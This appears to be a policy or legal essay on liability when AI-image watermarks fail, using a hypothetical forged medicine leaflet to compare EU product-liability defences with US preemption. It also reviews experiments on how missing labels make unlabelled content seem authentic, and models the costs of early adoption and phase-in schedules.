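A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

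A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", or that nobody could have discovered it given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, which includes published research the company never read. Knowledge that emerges after launch also counts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates has control. If the defect comes from the lack of an update needed for safety, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold.

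Member states may exclude this state-of-the-art defence. Those that already do can keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December. Others can exclude it for specific categories of product if doing so is proportionate and serves the public interest.

### One failed watermark under both systems

Suppose a rule requires image generators to use a watermark, M. A company launches a generator with M in January 2027. In March, researchers show that cropping an image erases the mark. The company knows of a better watermark, N, but does not add it. In June, someone uses the generator to fake a photograph of a medicine leaflet, crops it and posts it. A health app checks the picture with the company's detector, finds no mark and shows it to a patient, who takes a dangerous dose.

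The table shows how five versions of the rule would probably affect the patient's claim that the company should have used N. The American column is for a federal rule.

| What the rule says | Claim under US state law | Legal-requirements defence in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Use M and no other mark. | Federal law overrides it. | Succeeds |
| Use M. Other marks may be added. | It can go ahead. | Weak, because the company could have added N |
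| Use M or N, because the regulator wants to compare them. | Federal law overrides it. | Weak, because the company chose M |
| Use M or N, because N is expensive. | It can go ahead. | Weak, because the company chose M |
| Make the mark robust. | It can go ahead. | Fails, because the law did not require M |

American and European law differ on the third version. American courts ask whether the lawsuit would obstruct the regulator's plan, while the European defence depends on whether a legal requirement caused the defect. The EU's actual marking duty resembles the last version, since Article 50 names no method. The company would have to rely on the state-of-the-art defence, which the March research would probably defeat. The Directive sets no fixed period for replacing a technique once its failure is known, so a company that was working on N in June could still lose.

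The patient would also have to show that the missing mark caused the injury. The company could reply that the patient would have believed the leaflet anyway, or that the app should never have treated a missing mark as a sign of authenticity. European law helps the patient in some ways. The forger's part in the harm does not reduce what the company owes. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its test results, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The Directive also presumes a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, but a court might well decide that a marking duty exists to prevent deception, not overdoses.

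If the company had bought M from a supplier, the patient could probably claim against either of them. The company could then seek to recover what it paid from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small software firm and their contract ruled this out.

### The Code as shield and as evidence

Both sides in such a case could cite the Commission's marking Code. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) says the Code helps companies that comply defend themselves, but a claimant can also use its measures to argue that the defendant "knew, or ought to have known, exactly what good practice required".

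Following the Code protects a company most against regulators and negligence claims, where showing that it took care helps. It offers less protection against claims under the Directive, which do not depend on fault. Even against regulators the protection is incomplete, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

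The Code is most damaging as evidence against a signatory that did only part of what it promised. If the company in the example tested M in April, recorded the failure and changed nothing, its own records would support the patient's case. The company could not argue that it had to keep using M, because the Code allows substitutes. A company that never signed would face a similar comparison, since the Code is public and a court could ask why the company did less.

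This could tempt companies to test less, but not knowing would give them little protection in Europe, because signatories that skipped the tests would breach the Code, and the state-of-the-art defence depends on what anyone could have discovered.

### What people infer from a missing label

When a mark fails, more fakes go unlabeled, and people may take the missing label as a sign that the content is real. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this by showing 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines had an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, the average was 0.187 for false headlines that carried one and 0.229 for those that didn't.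 True headlines averaged 0.530 in the first group and 0.542 in the second. Among participants who were asked, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified the headlines without a warning.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who share political content online. The researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants would have considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines if there were no stamps at all. With stamps in use, they would have considered sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the false ones that had escaped. Labelling therefore reduces the sharing of false headlines only if it covers enough of them. If coverage is *c*, the break-even point is where

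16.1c + 36.2(1 − c) = 29.8,

which gives c = 32%. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same at any coverage, although it would probably shrink if people saw fewer stamps.

AI labels indicate how a picture was made, not whether a story is true. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI images, and labelled three of those six. The labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019. The rise was clearest for genuine photographs (0.024), where it is a benefit. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011 and not statistically significant. Using that lower figure, platforms would need to label 11% of AI images for the drop in belief to offset the rise, or 17% using the average for all unlabelled images.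 Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, or 33%, so by this measure the labels were still worth having.

Other experiments found effects of different sizes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero, because labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general.

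Labels can mislead people even when the technique behind them works perfectly, so a provider would not solve this problem by replacing a broken watermark with a perfect one. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether claims illustrated with human-made or AI images were true. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people in the groups that saw labels believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images and fewer of the true claims that came with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels.

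Pennycook and colleagues found that also stamping "TRUE" on verified headlines stopped unstamped false headlines from gaining an advantage. Signed metadata on genuine photographs could have the same effect, but it would make genuine pictures without a signature look less trustworthy. In the experiment, people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than they would have been without any stamps.

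A provider can at least add a notice to its detector that a missing mark does not prove authenticity, without needing a regulator's permission. This may not be enough, because Pennycook and colleagues told participants that headlines without a stamp might be unchecked, and the effect appeared anyway. Some people also doubt authentic content. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many took the real photograph for AI, and believing this lowered demand for the outlet's newsletter by about ten percentage points. Labels did little to correct such mistakes.

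### Who pays for the change

A company that adopts the required technique early has the most to lose if it fails. Suppose a watermarking system costs 100, the law allows a year to install it, and researchers break the watermark in the tenth month. A company that bought the system immediately has to replace it, while a competitor that waited has spent nothing. If the chance of such a failure is 30%, waiting saves 30 on average. Companies will therefore install the technique at the last minute, and the regulator will learn little about it before the deadline. Extending the deadline makes this worse, because it helps only companies that have not yet complied.

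Companies that adopt a technique early deserve some protection because their experience helps everyone else. Cash compensation is a poor way to provide it, since it would cost taxpayers money and remove a company's reason to buy a system that it can easily modify. Giving companies extra time to replace the technique is cheaper, but the public goes on trusting a mark that does not work. Suppose a hurried replacement costs a company 100, an orderly one costs 60, and the old mark causes 10 in harm each month. The saving of 40 justifies at most four extra months. A company that hid the failure should get no extra time, because it has already delayed the replacement.

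Regulators could also protect early movers from claims over harm that occurred before anyone could have known of the failure. In the EU, the state-of-the-art defence does this, except in member states that have excluded it. An American regulator would probably need Congress to provide the same protection.

Phasing in a requirement limits the early loss if the technique fails. *Heath v. General Motors Corp* (S.D. Ind. 1991) sets out the schedule for automatic crash protection under the 1984 rule, which covered 10% of cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all of them from September 1989. If a device had proved useless after two years, a company making 100 cars a year would have fitted it to 35 cars instead of 200. If the device had worked, 165 cars would have gone without it. A phase-in is therefore most useful when regulators are unsure whether a technique works, but it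 leads to the most deaths when the technique does work.
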